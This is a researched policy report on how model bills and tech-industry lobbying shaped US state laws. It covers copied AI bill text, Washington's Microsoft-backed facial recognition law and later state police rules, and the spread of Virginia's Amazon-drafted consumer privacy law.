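Hansen and colleagues studied copying in general, including copying from other states. They scored nearly 400 laws from 0 to 100 on how closely each resembled the most similar earlier law from another state. The Texas and Indiana laws on giving up newborn babies safely, which share whole passages but set different age limits, score 71. The researchers compared these scores with an index of legislators' pay, session length and staff funding. A law from California's legislature, which had the most resources, would score about 21 points lower than one from New Hampshire's,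 which had the fewest. If a model bill existed, the score rose by about nine points.

When the three parts of the index were separated, only staff funding still had a clear link with copying; session length did not. Each extra $100,000 per legislator was associated with a drop in copying of about four points, but this link was no longer statistically significant in a second test that made weaker assumptions about the data. The evidence linking copying to small staffs is therefore only suggestive, though stronger than the evidence linking it to short sessions.

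Other findings fit the usual explanation less well. Jansa and Garrett cite research by Mary Kroeger, who found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both results may hold, because an experienced legislator who sponsors many bills can introduce more ALEC bills than a newcomer even if they make up a smaller share of everything that legislator sponsors. A larger staff also doesn't guarantee original drafting. Pennsylvania has a full-time legislature, but the director of its non-partisan drafting office told the 2019 investigation that the office itself often copies from model bills.

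ALEC defends its role by saying that it supplies expertise and elected members decide what to do with it. Bill Meierling, an ALEC executive, told the investigation that companies share their views, but voters can remove a legislator who fails to represent them. Some members value the help, including Gene Whisnant, an Oregon legislator who called ALEC "a great resource". In 2012 his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week. Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun-control group, said of model bills, "This is how all laws are written."

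This defence is convincing when legislators know who wrote a bill and hear from its opponents. The interviews with sponsors suggest that many do not know who wrote their bills. Patrick Hope, a Democratic legislator in Virginia, said that even some of his progressive colleagues had sponsored ALEC bills, because they lacked staff and had heard only one side. A researcher quoted by Route Fifty (2022), a news site about state and local government, also warned that the more states copy, the less well their laws may work, and gave laws against bullying and teenage vaping as examples.

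### Copied text in AI bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) looked for copying in 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Their study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, is a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on AI law. They compared the bills with three model bills: one from ALEC; one reportedly from Workday, which sells software for managing employees; and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. They counted a bill as a close match if it contained near-copies of at least ten of a model's longer sentences.

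Twelve bills matched the Lawyers' Committee's text, nine matched Workday's and four matched ALEC's. Together that is at most 25 bills, or 1.4 percent of the total. The true share of copied bills is probably higher, because the study tested only three model bills and cut long bills down to the passages around certain keywords. A Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday's text also fell just outside the definition of a match.

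The dates also raise the possibility that some of the shared text came from the bills rather than the models. Four of the bills that matched the Lawyers' Committee's text date from 2023, but the group published its model only in December of that year. Two of ALEC's four matches date from 2024, and ALEC finished its model that August, after most legislatures had adjourned. The origin of the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 is clearer. It follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence, apart from a missing section on data security, and the group openly endorsed it.

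Six of the nine Workday matches were in Illinois, California and New York, which have some of the best-resourced state legislatures. This also counts against the idea that outside drafts appeal mainly to legislatures without staff. However, those three states introduce many AI bills, which gives more chances for a match. ALEC's four matches were in Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah, where legislators work part-time and Republicans held majorities, so either staffing or ideology could explain them.

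Workday's text matched three bills in 2023, five in 2024 and only one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and organised opposition may have contributed to the drop. The shorter period in 2025 probably does not explain all of it, because matches with the Lawyers' Committee's text rose from three to five.

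## Did Microsoft's facial recognition law head off bans?

Facial recognition is a good test of whether weak laws prevent strict ones, because states began regulating it early enough for the results to be visible. The software measures a face in an image, turns the measurements into a numerical template and compares that with stored templates. It can confirm that two photos show the same person, or identify a stranger by searching a database. The first state laws on it applied to companies, and they differed most in who could enforce them.

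### Who can sue over a face scan?

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face. A company must explain in writing what it is collecting and why, and get the person's written consent. People can sue a company that breaks these rules and claim $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 and Washington in 2017, but each state left enforcement to its attorney general.

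Washington also required less of companies. A business could enrol someone's biometric data for commercial use if it gave notice, obtained consent or offered a way to prevent later use, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020). The law excluded data from photographs, which much facial recognition software relies on.

The right to sue led to many lawsuits in Illinois. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's supreme court held that people need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a suit by users whose faces it had scanned to suggest names for photos. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the court decided that every scan is a separate violation. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint on 250 days would then have 500 claims, worth up to $500,000 at the lower rate. White Castle, a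 restaurant chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 Illinois kept the right to sue but limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company, which cuts that employee's claim to $1,000.

By August 2025, 23 states had passed or expanded laws against the mass collection of biometric data, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025), and most of them, like Texas and Washington, leave enforcement to state officials. That can still be expensive for companies. Texas brought its first case under its 2009 law only in 2022, but Meta, Facebook's owner, paid $1.4 billion to settle it two years later. Washington followed its weak law with a 2023 health-data law that covers biometric data and lets people sue.

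These laws did little to restrain the police. Illinois's act exempts government bodies, and a second 2017 Washington law covered state agencies but not city police departments. Cities were the first to broadly restrict police use of facial recognition.

### Two rival bills in Washington

San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Oakland soon did the same. At least seven US cities had blocked government use by March 2020, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*. Microsoft, which sold the technology, wanted rules on government use instead of bans. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* that the company had called in 2018 for "a legal floor of responsibility" to prevent a commercial race to the bottom.

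Washington, Microsoft's home state, considered a moratorium in 2019 but did not pass one. In 2020 its legislators considered two rival bills. One, Representative Debra Entenman's HB 2856, would have barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until July 2023. It would also have kept the technology out of shops, restaurants and other places open to the public, and let people who were harmed sue. Nine members of a House committee recommended it, including senior Republicans. Police chiefs, the state's business association and two companies that sell equipment to police, Axon and Motorola Solutions, testified against it.

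The other bill, SB 6280, allowed agencies to use the technology under certain conditions. Its main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft between legislative sessions, which Smith acknowledged when he thanked Nguyen for the law. Microsoft lobbied for the rules, according to The Next Web's *Washington state passes Microsoft-approved facial recognition laws* (2020). The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington wrote that Microsoft had strongly supported the first version. None of this shows that Microsoft wrote the bill.

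The House committee made the bill much stricter, as the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) describes. A city police department would have needed its council's approval before preparing to use facial recognition and again before using it. Agencies that already had the software would have had to stop using it until they complied, and any surveillance with it would have required a warrant. The House also added rules for companies, a subject legislators were debating separately in the Washington Privacy Act.

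The Senate refused the House's changes, so the two chambers negotiated a compromise. On 12 March 2020, the last day of the session, the House passed it 53 to 43 and the Senate 27 to 21. The compromise applied only to state and local agencies and dropped the requirement for council approval.

Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on 31 March but vetoed one section, which would have created a task force to study the technology and recommend changes to the law. He said the legislature had not funded the task force. Eight of its seats were for groups representing communities that surveillance had historically affected. The ACLU of Washington had already opposed the bill, and the veto removed one of the few parts that gave those communities a formal role.

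### Safeguards without penalties

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020) requires an agency that wants to use facial recognition to first file a notice of intent with its city council or equivalent body, stating the purpose. The agency must then write an accountability report on the software, the data it uses, its rate of false matches and its possible effects on civil rights. It must take public comments and hold at least three community meetings before finishing the report. It must publish the report at least 90 days before using the software and update it every two years.

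Before an agency uses the software for decisions with serious consequences, such as those on housing, jobs or criminal justice, it must test the software in realistic conditions. A trained person with the power to change the decision must also review it. Vendors must let outsiders test their software for differences in accuracy between groups, such as people of different races. If the tests reveal a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it.

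The strictest rules, on surveillance, require an agency to get a warrant before identifying people in real time or tracking them over time, except in an emergency or, with a court order, to find a missing person or identify a dead one. A detective with a still image of a burglar from a shop's camera can search for a match without a warrant once the department has completed its report. The match cannot by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and the defendant must be told of the search before trial. The detective would normally need a warrant to follow a named suspect through the city's cameras.

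Smith argued that outside testing would help the market work by showing customers which products are accurate, giving vendors more reason to improve. King County Council's *Revised Staff Report* (2021) cites a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis services that found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Smith also argued that debates over banning the technology had ended in gridlock, whereas rules on its use could protect people while helping police find missing persons.

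Some local officials thought even these rules were too burdensome. *Changes to facial recognition fails to bring relief for local government* (Swanson and Ewing, 2020) reported that several organisations had objected to the required process and reporting. At a House hearing, opponents who thought the rules too weak in effect accused the industry of trying to forestall a ban, arguing that it wanted weak rules to "avoid the real debate about whether this technology should be allowed at all."

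The ACLU of Washington's strongest objection was that the law had no enforcement mechanism. Agencies would face no penalty for ignoring it, and nobody had to approve their reports. The group also complained that agencies could keep using facial recognition while they wrote their reports. That is true of agencies with existing contracts, which do not need a report until they renew or extend those contracts, but an agency new to the technology must finish its report first.

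The group also claimed that police could scan whole crowds at stadiums without restriction. The final law does require a warrant to match faces in a live crowd against a list of known people. But the warrant rule does not cover a one-off search of recorded footage, so police could film the crowd and identify people in it later. Agencies could also use the software to help decide whether to give someone food, water or housing, as long as a trained person reviewed the decision.

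### Did the bans stop?

SB 6280 contains no clause that overrides local law. Its findings state that agencies "may use" facial recognition to find missing persons, but this does not oblige a city to buy the technology. On 1 June 2021, a month before most of SB 6280 took effect, King County, which includes Seattle and has 2.3 million people, banned its departments from using facial recognition. Li reports in *King County, Wash., Bans Government Facial Recognition* that the council voted unanimously. The county's staff had compared the ordinance with SB 6280 point by point without suggesting that the state law prevented the ban.

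The county's ban covers the sheriff's office and lets people sue over violations, so it is stricter than SB 6280 on both use and enforcement. But it does not apply to city police or private companies, and county departments may use evidence from facial recognition if they did not request it.

Bellingham, a city in the north of the state, followed in November 2021. Its voters approved a ban on the city's use of facial recognition and crime-prediction software by 16,630 votes to 12,445, according to the Whatcom County Auditor's *November 2, 2021 General Election* (2021). KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported that the city council had urged voters to reject the measure. The council could not keep it off the ballot because campaigners had collected enough signatures.

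SB 6280 did not stop local bans, either legally or by satisfying everyone who wanted them, but it may have discouraged some. A council with no strong view could have decided that the state had already dealt with the subject, and there would be little record of such a decision.

There is better evidence that the law reduced support for a statewide moratorium. The moratorium lost its most important advocate when its sponsor, Entenman, accepted the milder law. In Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*, Entenman called the final text "a sensible compromise" with adequate guardrails.

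But the moratorium probably would not have passed in 2020 even without SB 6280. The Senate had refused a version of the bill that allowed facial recognition with a council's approval, so it was unlikely to accept a three-year ban. The legislature had also failed to pass a moratorium the year before, when SB 6280 was not yet law. The ACLU of Washington promised to keep pushing for a moratorium, but the state has not adopted one. Without SB 6280, supporters might have returned with more votes, particularly after the protests against police violence in the summer of 2020. During those protests, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until Congress regulated it.

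### California rejected a similar bill

In February 2020, while SB 6280 was still before Washington's legislature, California Assemblymember Ed Chau introduced AB 2261. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2261* (2020) analyses the version Chau put forward in May. That version required accountability reports, "meaningful human review" and the same "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" as Washington's law. Chau cited that law as a reason for California to act.

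AB 2261 was broader than its counterpart in Washington. It also covered companies, which would have needed consent before adding someone's face to a system used in a place open to the public. They could have skipped consent for security purposes only with probable cause to believe the person had committed a serious crime. The state auditor would have checked government agencies' compliance every two years. Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill, with penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one.

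Microsoft lobbied for AB 2261, according to StateScoop, a news site about state government. Dozens of civil rights groups opposed the bill because they saw it as an endorsement of surveillance, HuffPost reported. The privacy committee approved it on 5 May, but on 3 June, during the protests, the Assembly's appropriations committee declined to advance it.

Civil liberties groups kept defeating such bills in California. AB 1814, which died in 2024, was the third in five years that would have authorised government use, according to the ACLU of Northern California. But the state did not pass a ban instead, and its one statewide limit on police use, a prohibition on facial recognition with body cameras, expired in January 2023. City bans such as San Francisco's continued, but police elsewhere in the state had fewer statutory limits than police in Washington.

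SB 6280's text did better in Colorado, whose 2022 law has the same notice of intent, accountability report and human review.

### Virginia replaced its own near-ban

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police, but not state police, from buying or using facial recognition without express authorisation, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. A year later, legislators from both parties replaced the law with SB 741, which permits the technology for listed purposes.

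The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, in the version that applied until July 2026, lists 14 purposes for which police may use the technology. They may try to identify anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime, as well as victims, witnesses, missing persons and people in lawful detention. They may not track an identified person through public places in real time. They also may not cite a match in a warrant application, whereas Washington lets police do so alongside other evidence.

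The software must correctly identify people who are in the database at least 98 percent of the time in a relevant federal test and perform about equally well across demographic groups. A program could meet the 98 percent requirement and still produce false matches for people who are not in the database, which is one reason the state police must have a policy for a second examiner to confirm results. An operator who breaks the state police's policy commits a misdemeanour, and the department must dismiss anyone who does so twice. SB 6280 has no comparable penalty.

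Local police must adopt the state's model policy or write one that meets or exceeds its standards, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Departments can therefore set stricter rules than the state's.

The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) called Virginia's replacement law the country's most stringent on the use of facial recognition. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, and its comparison leaves out places that had banned the technology. The paper also points out that every Senate member of the Virginia Legislative Black Caucus voted for the change, although civil liberties groups had warned of racial bias. The ACLU of Virginia asked why the state was rushing to expand an unreliable practice, and nearly 900 people emailed Governor Glenn Youngkin asking him to veto it.

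In this case, a strict law was already in force, but a permissive one removed it after only a year.

### Police use in 2026

By the end of 2024, 15 states had limited police use of facial recognition, up from 12 two years earlier. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) sorts their main rules as follows.

| Rule for police | States |
|---|---|
| Warrant, court order or probable cause | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
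| Serious crimes only | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
| Defendants must be told | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| A match cannot be the only basis for an arrest | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
| Testing and accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia |
| No use with body cameras | New Hampshire, Oregon |

Minnesota, the fifteenth state, has a narrower limit. Washington is not in the first row because its warrant rule does not cover an ordinary search for a match. New Jersey's rule came from a court.

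Several states went further than Washington after 2020. Montana passed a warrant rule in 2023. Utah already limited police use of facial recognition to investigations of serious crimes, and it added a warrant requirement in 2024, so its first law did not prevent a stronger one. Both states make exceptions for emergencies. Laperruque argues that a warrant rule should seldom hinder a real investigation, because a photo of someone committing a crime usually provides probable cause.

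Progress has since slowed. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* (2026) still counts 15 states with limits and 35 without clear, binding standards. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states with laws specifically on the technology, plus 23 local jurisdictions.

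Stricter bills keep appearing, including in states that already have weaker rules. In February 2026, Minnesota legislators introduced a bill to ban all state and local government use of facial recognition (Townhall, *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition*, 2026). New Hampshire's House killed a warrant bill that spring. In New Jersey, two pending bills would require the attorney general to study how police use facial recognition and AI and to recommend statewide policies (Janoski, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*, 2026).

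These state laws cannot control how federal agents use their own equipment and databases. In September 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using facial recognition, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

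## How did a bill drafted by an Amazon lobbyist become the usual state privacy law?

The facial recognition rules that Microsoft backed spread little beyond Washington and Colorado. But a consumer privacy bill that also began in Washington provided the structure for most comprehensive state privacy laws, meaning those that cover personal data in most industries.

### From California to Virginia

California passed the first such law in 2018, under pressure from a proposed ballot question. The law let people see the data a company held about them and stop the company from selling it. Two years later, voters approved an initiative that strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it.

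Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) draws on hundreds of internal Amazon documents, several of which deal with the California bill. "We strongly prefer no regulation," Amazon wrote in one policy update, adding that if regulation became inevitable, the company would seek amendments to narrow it as far as possible. Its lobbyists had already supplied wording for Washington's 2017 biometric law, and the company concluded in an internal paper that the law would have "little, if any" direct impact on it. Amazon told Reuters that the article relied on early, incomplete drafts, and that it opposed "poorly crafted" state bills partly because it would prefer one national law, but it did not name a federal privacy bill it had supported.

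The Washington Privacy Act of 2019 gave companies an early chance to shape an alternative to California's law. The bill took its structure from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026), a report for the campaign group Issue One, describes how Microsoft led the lobbying. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, phoned legislators, and a policy director, Ryan Harkins, marked up the draft and crossed out sections. The company's lobbying spending in the state rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to just over $1 million in 2019, though that total covers every subject it lobbied on. The attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, but legislators left it out.

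The bill failed that April. Privacy and consumer groups in Washington fought later versions, and by 2021 the act had failed for the third time, according to The Register (2022). But Virginia had adopted the text.

State senator Dave Marsden, the chief sponsor of Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, told the news site The Markup that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft (Feathers and Ng, 2022, *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*). He acknowledged that some people would find the arrangement self-serving, "but there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything." In his view, privacy groups had been "asleep at the switch".

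Those groups did object, but only after the House had passed its version 89 to 9 and the Senate had passed an identical companion 36 to 0. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the bill "very weak" and joined other national groups and Virginia consumer advocates in asking for amendments. The bill became law in March 2021 and took effect in January 2023. Amazon's political donations in Virginia had grown tenfold, from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, but with margins that wide, the lack of organised opposition probably mattered more than the money.

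Marsden also relied on the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, for "neutral answering of questions". Amazon had referred Marsden to the forum and disclosed that it was one of the forum's funders. At a Senate hearing, Marsden introduced the forum's Stacey Gray as an expert who was not advocating for any industry, and mentioned "some corporate funding" without naming Amazon. The forum told Feathers and Ng that large technology companies provide only a "small percentage" of its money and that donors do not set its agenda. Feathers and Ng found that technology companies made up more than 75 percent of the funders it listed. Both could be true, because the list does not show how much each funder gave. The forum would not identify the two donors who supplied 66 percent of its grants and contributions in 2020.

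### What Virginia's law contains and omits

While the bill was pending, Gray and forum colleagues Sanderson and Adams summarised it clause by clause in *Emerging Patchwork or Laboratories of Democracy*. The table uses their summary to answer the seven questions used to judge how permissive a bill is.

| Question | Virginia's bill, February 2021 |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or of 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling data. Data about people as employees is outside the bill. |
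| Prohibitions | No collection or use of sensitive data without opt-in consent. No use of data that breaks existing discrimination laws. |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only |
| Cure | 30 days |
| Penalties | Up to $7,500 per violation |
| Exemptions | Government bodies, non-profits, and health-care and financial companies that federal privacy laws already cover |
| Override | None listed |

The bill also gave people the right to see, correct, delete and copy their data. They could opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising, and of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Sensitive data included health diagnoses, religion, sexual orientation, immigration status and precise location. Companies that used sensitive data, sold personal data or ran targeted advertising had to assess the risks in writing and show the assessment to the attorney general on request.

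Virginia went further than California on sensitive data, since California at the time required neither opt-in consent nor risk assessments. Gray and colleagues make this point. Their employer takes money from the industry, but the provisions they cite are real.

The omissions matter more for ordinary data, such as a record of the articles someone reads. A company could collect as much of this data as it wanted for any purpose listed in its privacy notice, and needed consent only for a new purpose incompatible with those listed. A weather app that listed advertising as a purpose could build a profile of each user's reading habits until the user objected. California requires companies to obey an opt-out signal that people can set their browsers to send to every website. Virginia's bill had no such requirement, so people would have to object to each company separately.

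Consumers also could not sue under Virginia's bill, which left all enforcement to the attorney general, while California let people sue over security failures. EFF argued that the cure period weakened even the attorney general's enforcement by giving companies an easy way to avoid it. Supporters told legislators that the cure period would get results for consumers faster and at less cost. EFF also objected to the bill letting companies charge more, or offer worse service, to customers who opted out of targeted advertising or the sale of their data.

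Virginia's law could affect other states only through copying and lobbying.

### Exporting the text

Within weeks of Virginia's vote, *Privacy Wars* (Feathers, 2021), first published by The Markup, reviewed bills and laws in more than 20 states. In 14 of them, legislators were considering privacy bills built on the same framework as Virginia's or a weaker one. Most bills that let people sue or required opt-in consent for tracking died in committee or were rewritten. North Dakota's bill had both features and lost 75 to 19. Only opponents testified at its hearing, including AT&T, a data broker and several technology trade groups.

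One of those groups was the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, and telecommunications and credit card companies. The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield* cites R.J. Cross of the consumer group PIRG as saying that the coalition formed in 2008, shortly after Illinois gave people the right to sue over biometric data. The lawyer Andrew Kingman has been its main representative in statehouses. The coalition asked Hawaii's legislators to kill a privacy bill because it differed too much from Virginia's. In Vermont, another trade group, TechNet, urged legislators to learn from Virginia instead of California.

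Cross said the coalition had got a private right of action removed in "just about" every state where it lobbied. Cross campaigns against the coalition, and some of those provisions would probably have failed even without its lobbying. But as of June 2026, no state's comprehensive privacy law gave individuals a general right to sue companies for violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026). California still lets them sue only over security failures.

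Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TechNet or the coalition in 31 states while those states considered privacy bills. Many states do not make lobbyists say which bills they work on, so some of the 445 may not have worked on the privacy bills. Other states lacked up-to-date records, so the count may also be too low.

A single company can also speak through several groups. When Alaska considered a privacy bill, Microsoft submitted comments, and so did five associations it had founded or belonged to. Sara Love, a Maryland legislator, told The Record that the same companies were "quadruple-dipping", which made opposition look broader than it was.

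Legislators and advocates also told The Record that lobbyists offered Connecticut's or Delaware's law as a model in Democratic states, and Virginia's law or Utah's even weaker one in Republican states. This counts against the argument that companies mainly want uniform rules. But the texts share most of their structure, and a company might accept some variation to get a familiar law passed.

Kingman replied that consumers deserve clear rights whatever state they live in, and that businesses need certainty to plan and invest. Some legislators agree. Marjorie Smith, who helped write New Hampshire's law, found the argument that states should pass similar laws while Congress does nothing compelling. She also said that companies had tried to weaken the bill and failed.

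### Different routes to a similar law

Connecticut passed the milder law after stricter bills failed. Bob Duff, the Senate majority leader, introduced a privacy bill with a private right of action in 2020, and said the hearing room was "filled with every single lobbyist I've ever known in Hartford". That bill and a revised one in 2021 both failed after opposition from technology groups, hospitals, health insurers, carmakers and retailers. In 2022 another senator, James Maroney, got a law close to Virginia's passed, and acknowledged that it was a compromise shaped in talks with Kingman. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, supported it only to keep out something weaker, according to Zeng and colleagues.

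The lobbying may have caused the two earlier defeats, but the milder law cannot have, since it came later. Even the majority leader had been unable to pass a private right of action, so Maroney had good reason to settle for less.

Utah had no comparable fight. In late 2019, a constituent who represented technology companies in California phoned state senator Kirk Cullimore, suggested a business-friendly privacy law and sent some wording, which Cullimore introduced as a bill. Over the next two sessions, five large technology companies registered 23 lobbyists in Utah, 13 of them new to the state. A lobbyist for the coalition helped with the replacement text that Cullimore presented in February 2022. Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group to ask for stronger protections at the public hearings. The law, signed that March, dropped several of Virginia's protections, including opt-in consent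 for sensitive data and the right to correct errors.

Kentucky offers better evidence that a Virginia-style law displaced a stricter one. Senator Whitney Westerfield promoted a strong bill for several years, and the Senate passed it in 2023. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund report that the state later enacted a Virginia-style law instead. But only evidence from the House could show that members turned the stricter bill down because a milder one was available.

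The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) campaigns for stronger privacy laws. In January 2025 the two groups graded all 19 comprehensive state privacy laws enacted by then.

| Grade | States and scores |
|---|---|
| B+ to B- | California 69, Maryland 52 |
| C+ to C- | Colorado 42, New Jersey 36, Minnesota 34, Oregon 31, Delaware 30 |
| D | Connecticut 22, New Hampshire 22, Montana 20 |
| F | Rhode Island 18, Texas 15, Kentucky 14, Nebraska 14, Indiana 11, Virginia 11, Utah 6, Tennessee 6, Iowa 4 |

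The grades measure how close each law comes to the one these groups want, with strict limits on data collection and a right to sue. Someone who thought lawsuits did more harm than good would rank the states differently, but the scores are still useful for comparing laws that share a template. Of the 17 states that passed laws after Virginia, 13 scored higher than Virginia, one scored the same and three scored lower. Legislators who started from the template usually added to it, though often not much.

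The scores also cast doubt on some of the advocates' own claims. *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws*, from the racial justice group Color of Change, puts 17 states in the "industry-drafted" category, which is every state in the table except California and Maryland. One of the 17 is New Jersey, where the bill's sponsor, Raj Mukherji, wrote it himself and fended off what he called "copy-and-paste" opposition from dozens of lobbyists. TechNet had asked legislators to delay the bill.

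No industry-written privacy bill passed in 2025, which Zeng and colleagues see as a sign of growing resistance. But no state enacted a comprehensive privacy law that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Releases Updated Report on the State Comprehensive Privacy Law Landscape*. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont then enacted such laws in 2026. Codamail's online directory *US State Privacy Laws* (2026) puts the total at 24, or 23 without Florida's law, which applies only to very large companies.

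### Maine had two bills and passed neither

In its 2023–2024 session, Maine's legislature considered both a strict privacy bill and a Virginia-style one. Representative Maggie O'Neil's LD 1977 would have limited companies to collecting the data their services need, defined sensitive data broadly, and let people sue. Senator Lisa Keim's LD 1973 followed the Virginia and Connecticut laws, and lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter worked with Keim on the first draft.

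Thirty-five groups submitted written testimony on O'Neil's bill for a hearing in October 2023. Kingman argued that other states already had a "clear state privacy template" that covered nearly a quarter of the US population, and that the bill would isolate Maine's economy. Microsoft, carmakers, advertisers and the state chamber of commerce also wanted Maine to match other states. Insurers and bankers asked for exemptions because federal law already governed their data. Car dealers and retailers feared lawsuits from people who had suffered no harm.

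Zeng and colleagues describe local businesses as political cover for large technology companies. That may be right in some cases, but a Maine savings bank and the retailer L.L. Bean, which both opposed the bill, had their own reasons to object, because they would have had to comply with it and could have been sued under it.

O'Neil's bill drew 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. Groups on both sides of a bill have to file, and Maine's lobbying clients report their spending month by month, so one client can account for several reports. Zeng and colleagues could trace only modest sums. The coalition spent about $44,000 between October 2023 and April 2024, and Meta spent $20,400 in the first four months of 2024. Both figures cover months when neither reported lobbying on anything except these two bills.

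The session ended on 17 April 2024 without either bill becoming law, and by July 2026 Maine still had no comprehensive privacy law. Zeng and colleagues believe the industry uses milder bills in this way to divide support and block both proposals. In Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech Tried to Kill My State's Privacy Bill*, a Vermont legislator describes a different strategy, in which lobbyists first tried to stop a strong bill and turned to weakening it only if that failed.

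The evidence from Maine fits the first account, since company lobbyists helped write Keim's bill while their trade groups attacked O'Neil's. It also fits a simpler one, that the companies wanted Keim's bill to pass and lost. So many local employers opposed O'Neil's bill that it might have failed even without a rival. Zeng and colleagues quote no legislator who would have voted for O'Neil's bill but held out for Keim's. If some did, Keim's permissive bill kept O'Neil's strict one from passing even though it failed too, and the companies made no concessions.

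### Montana's sponsor held out for a stronger text

A year earlier in Montana, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican who had failed to pass a stricter privacy bill in 2019, modeled a new bill on Connecticut's law. Zolnikov told The Record that technology companies agreed to this "and then attempted to water it down" to something closer to Utah's law. They told him the single opt-out signal was unproven. They also wanted companies to be able to change their practices "in perpetuity", which seems to mean a right to cure with no end date. Several times they described a major change as a small one.

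Montana's part-time legislature has few staff. National lobbyists gave Zolnikov their edits by email and phone, often at the last minute, and never met him in person. Zeng and colleagues report that Kingman praised the bill at a hearing while privately urging Zolnikov to abandon the Connecticut model.

Then someone sent Zolnikov testimony from Maryland, a Democratic state, in which a technology lobbyist had asked legislators to pass Connecticut's text unchanged. He took this as an insult to Montana and refused to switch to the weaker version. His law passed in May 2023.

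Montana's law scored 20 on the scorecard, against 22 for Connecticut's and 6 for Utah's, so Zolnikov's holding out made a difference. But the law still earned a D and does not let people sue, and Kingman had helped negotiate the text that Zolnikov defended. Lobbyists who disliked O'Neil's bill in Maine could work with another sponsor, but in Montana they needed Zolnikov's agreement. They lost his trust when he discovered that they had told another state something different.

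### Is a modest privacy law better than none?

Color of Change calls laws on the Virginia model "worse than nothing", because they give people the illusion of privacy and could serve as the basis for a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. That illusion could also keep a stronger law from passing. Marsden thought the public "largely indifferent" to data privacy, but EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund cite a survey in which more than 80 percent of Americans were concerned about how companies use their data. Both could be right if people worry about privacy but don't vote or campaign on it.

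The argument for a modest law is that it gives people some protection while they wait for a stronger one. Before 2023, no general Virginia law required companies to get consent before collecting someone's precise location, or to delete a person's data on request. The gain was smaller where companies had already changed their practices because of California's law. Amazon, for instance, had let customers nationwide request their data since 2020, so Virginia's right of access added little for them.

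Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports criticised technology companies for pushing weak legislation in the states, yet his organisation backed Connecticut's compromise. In 2022 he suggested to The Register that "fairly strong" laws in states such as California and Connecticut had made a federal law more likely. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund later gave Connecticut a D.

According to Marsden, Virginia had no rival draft, so its residents probably lost little in the short run when the state settled for a modest law. Kentucky's residents may have lost more, because their Senate had already voted for a stronger bill. A modest law can also be a first step, and several states, including Virginia, have since strengthened theirs.

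Advocates have also learned to use templates. EPIC has published a model bill, the State Data Privacy Act, that builds on Connecticut's law and adds limits on data collection and a right to sue. Love likewise started with Delaware's text when she drafted what became Maryland's much stricter law, while lobbyists pressed her to keep the original wording.

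## What happened to the state bills on AI that makes decisions about people?

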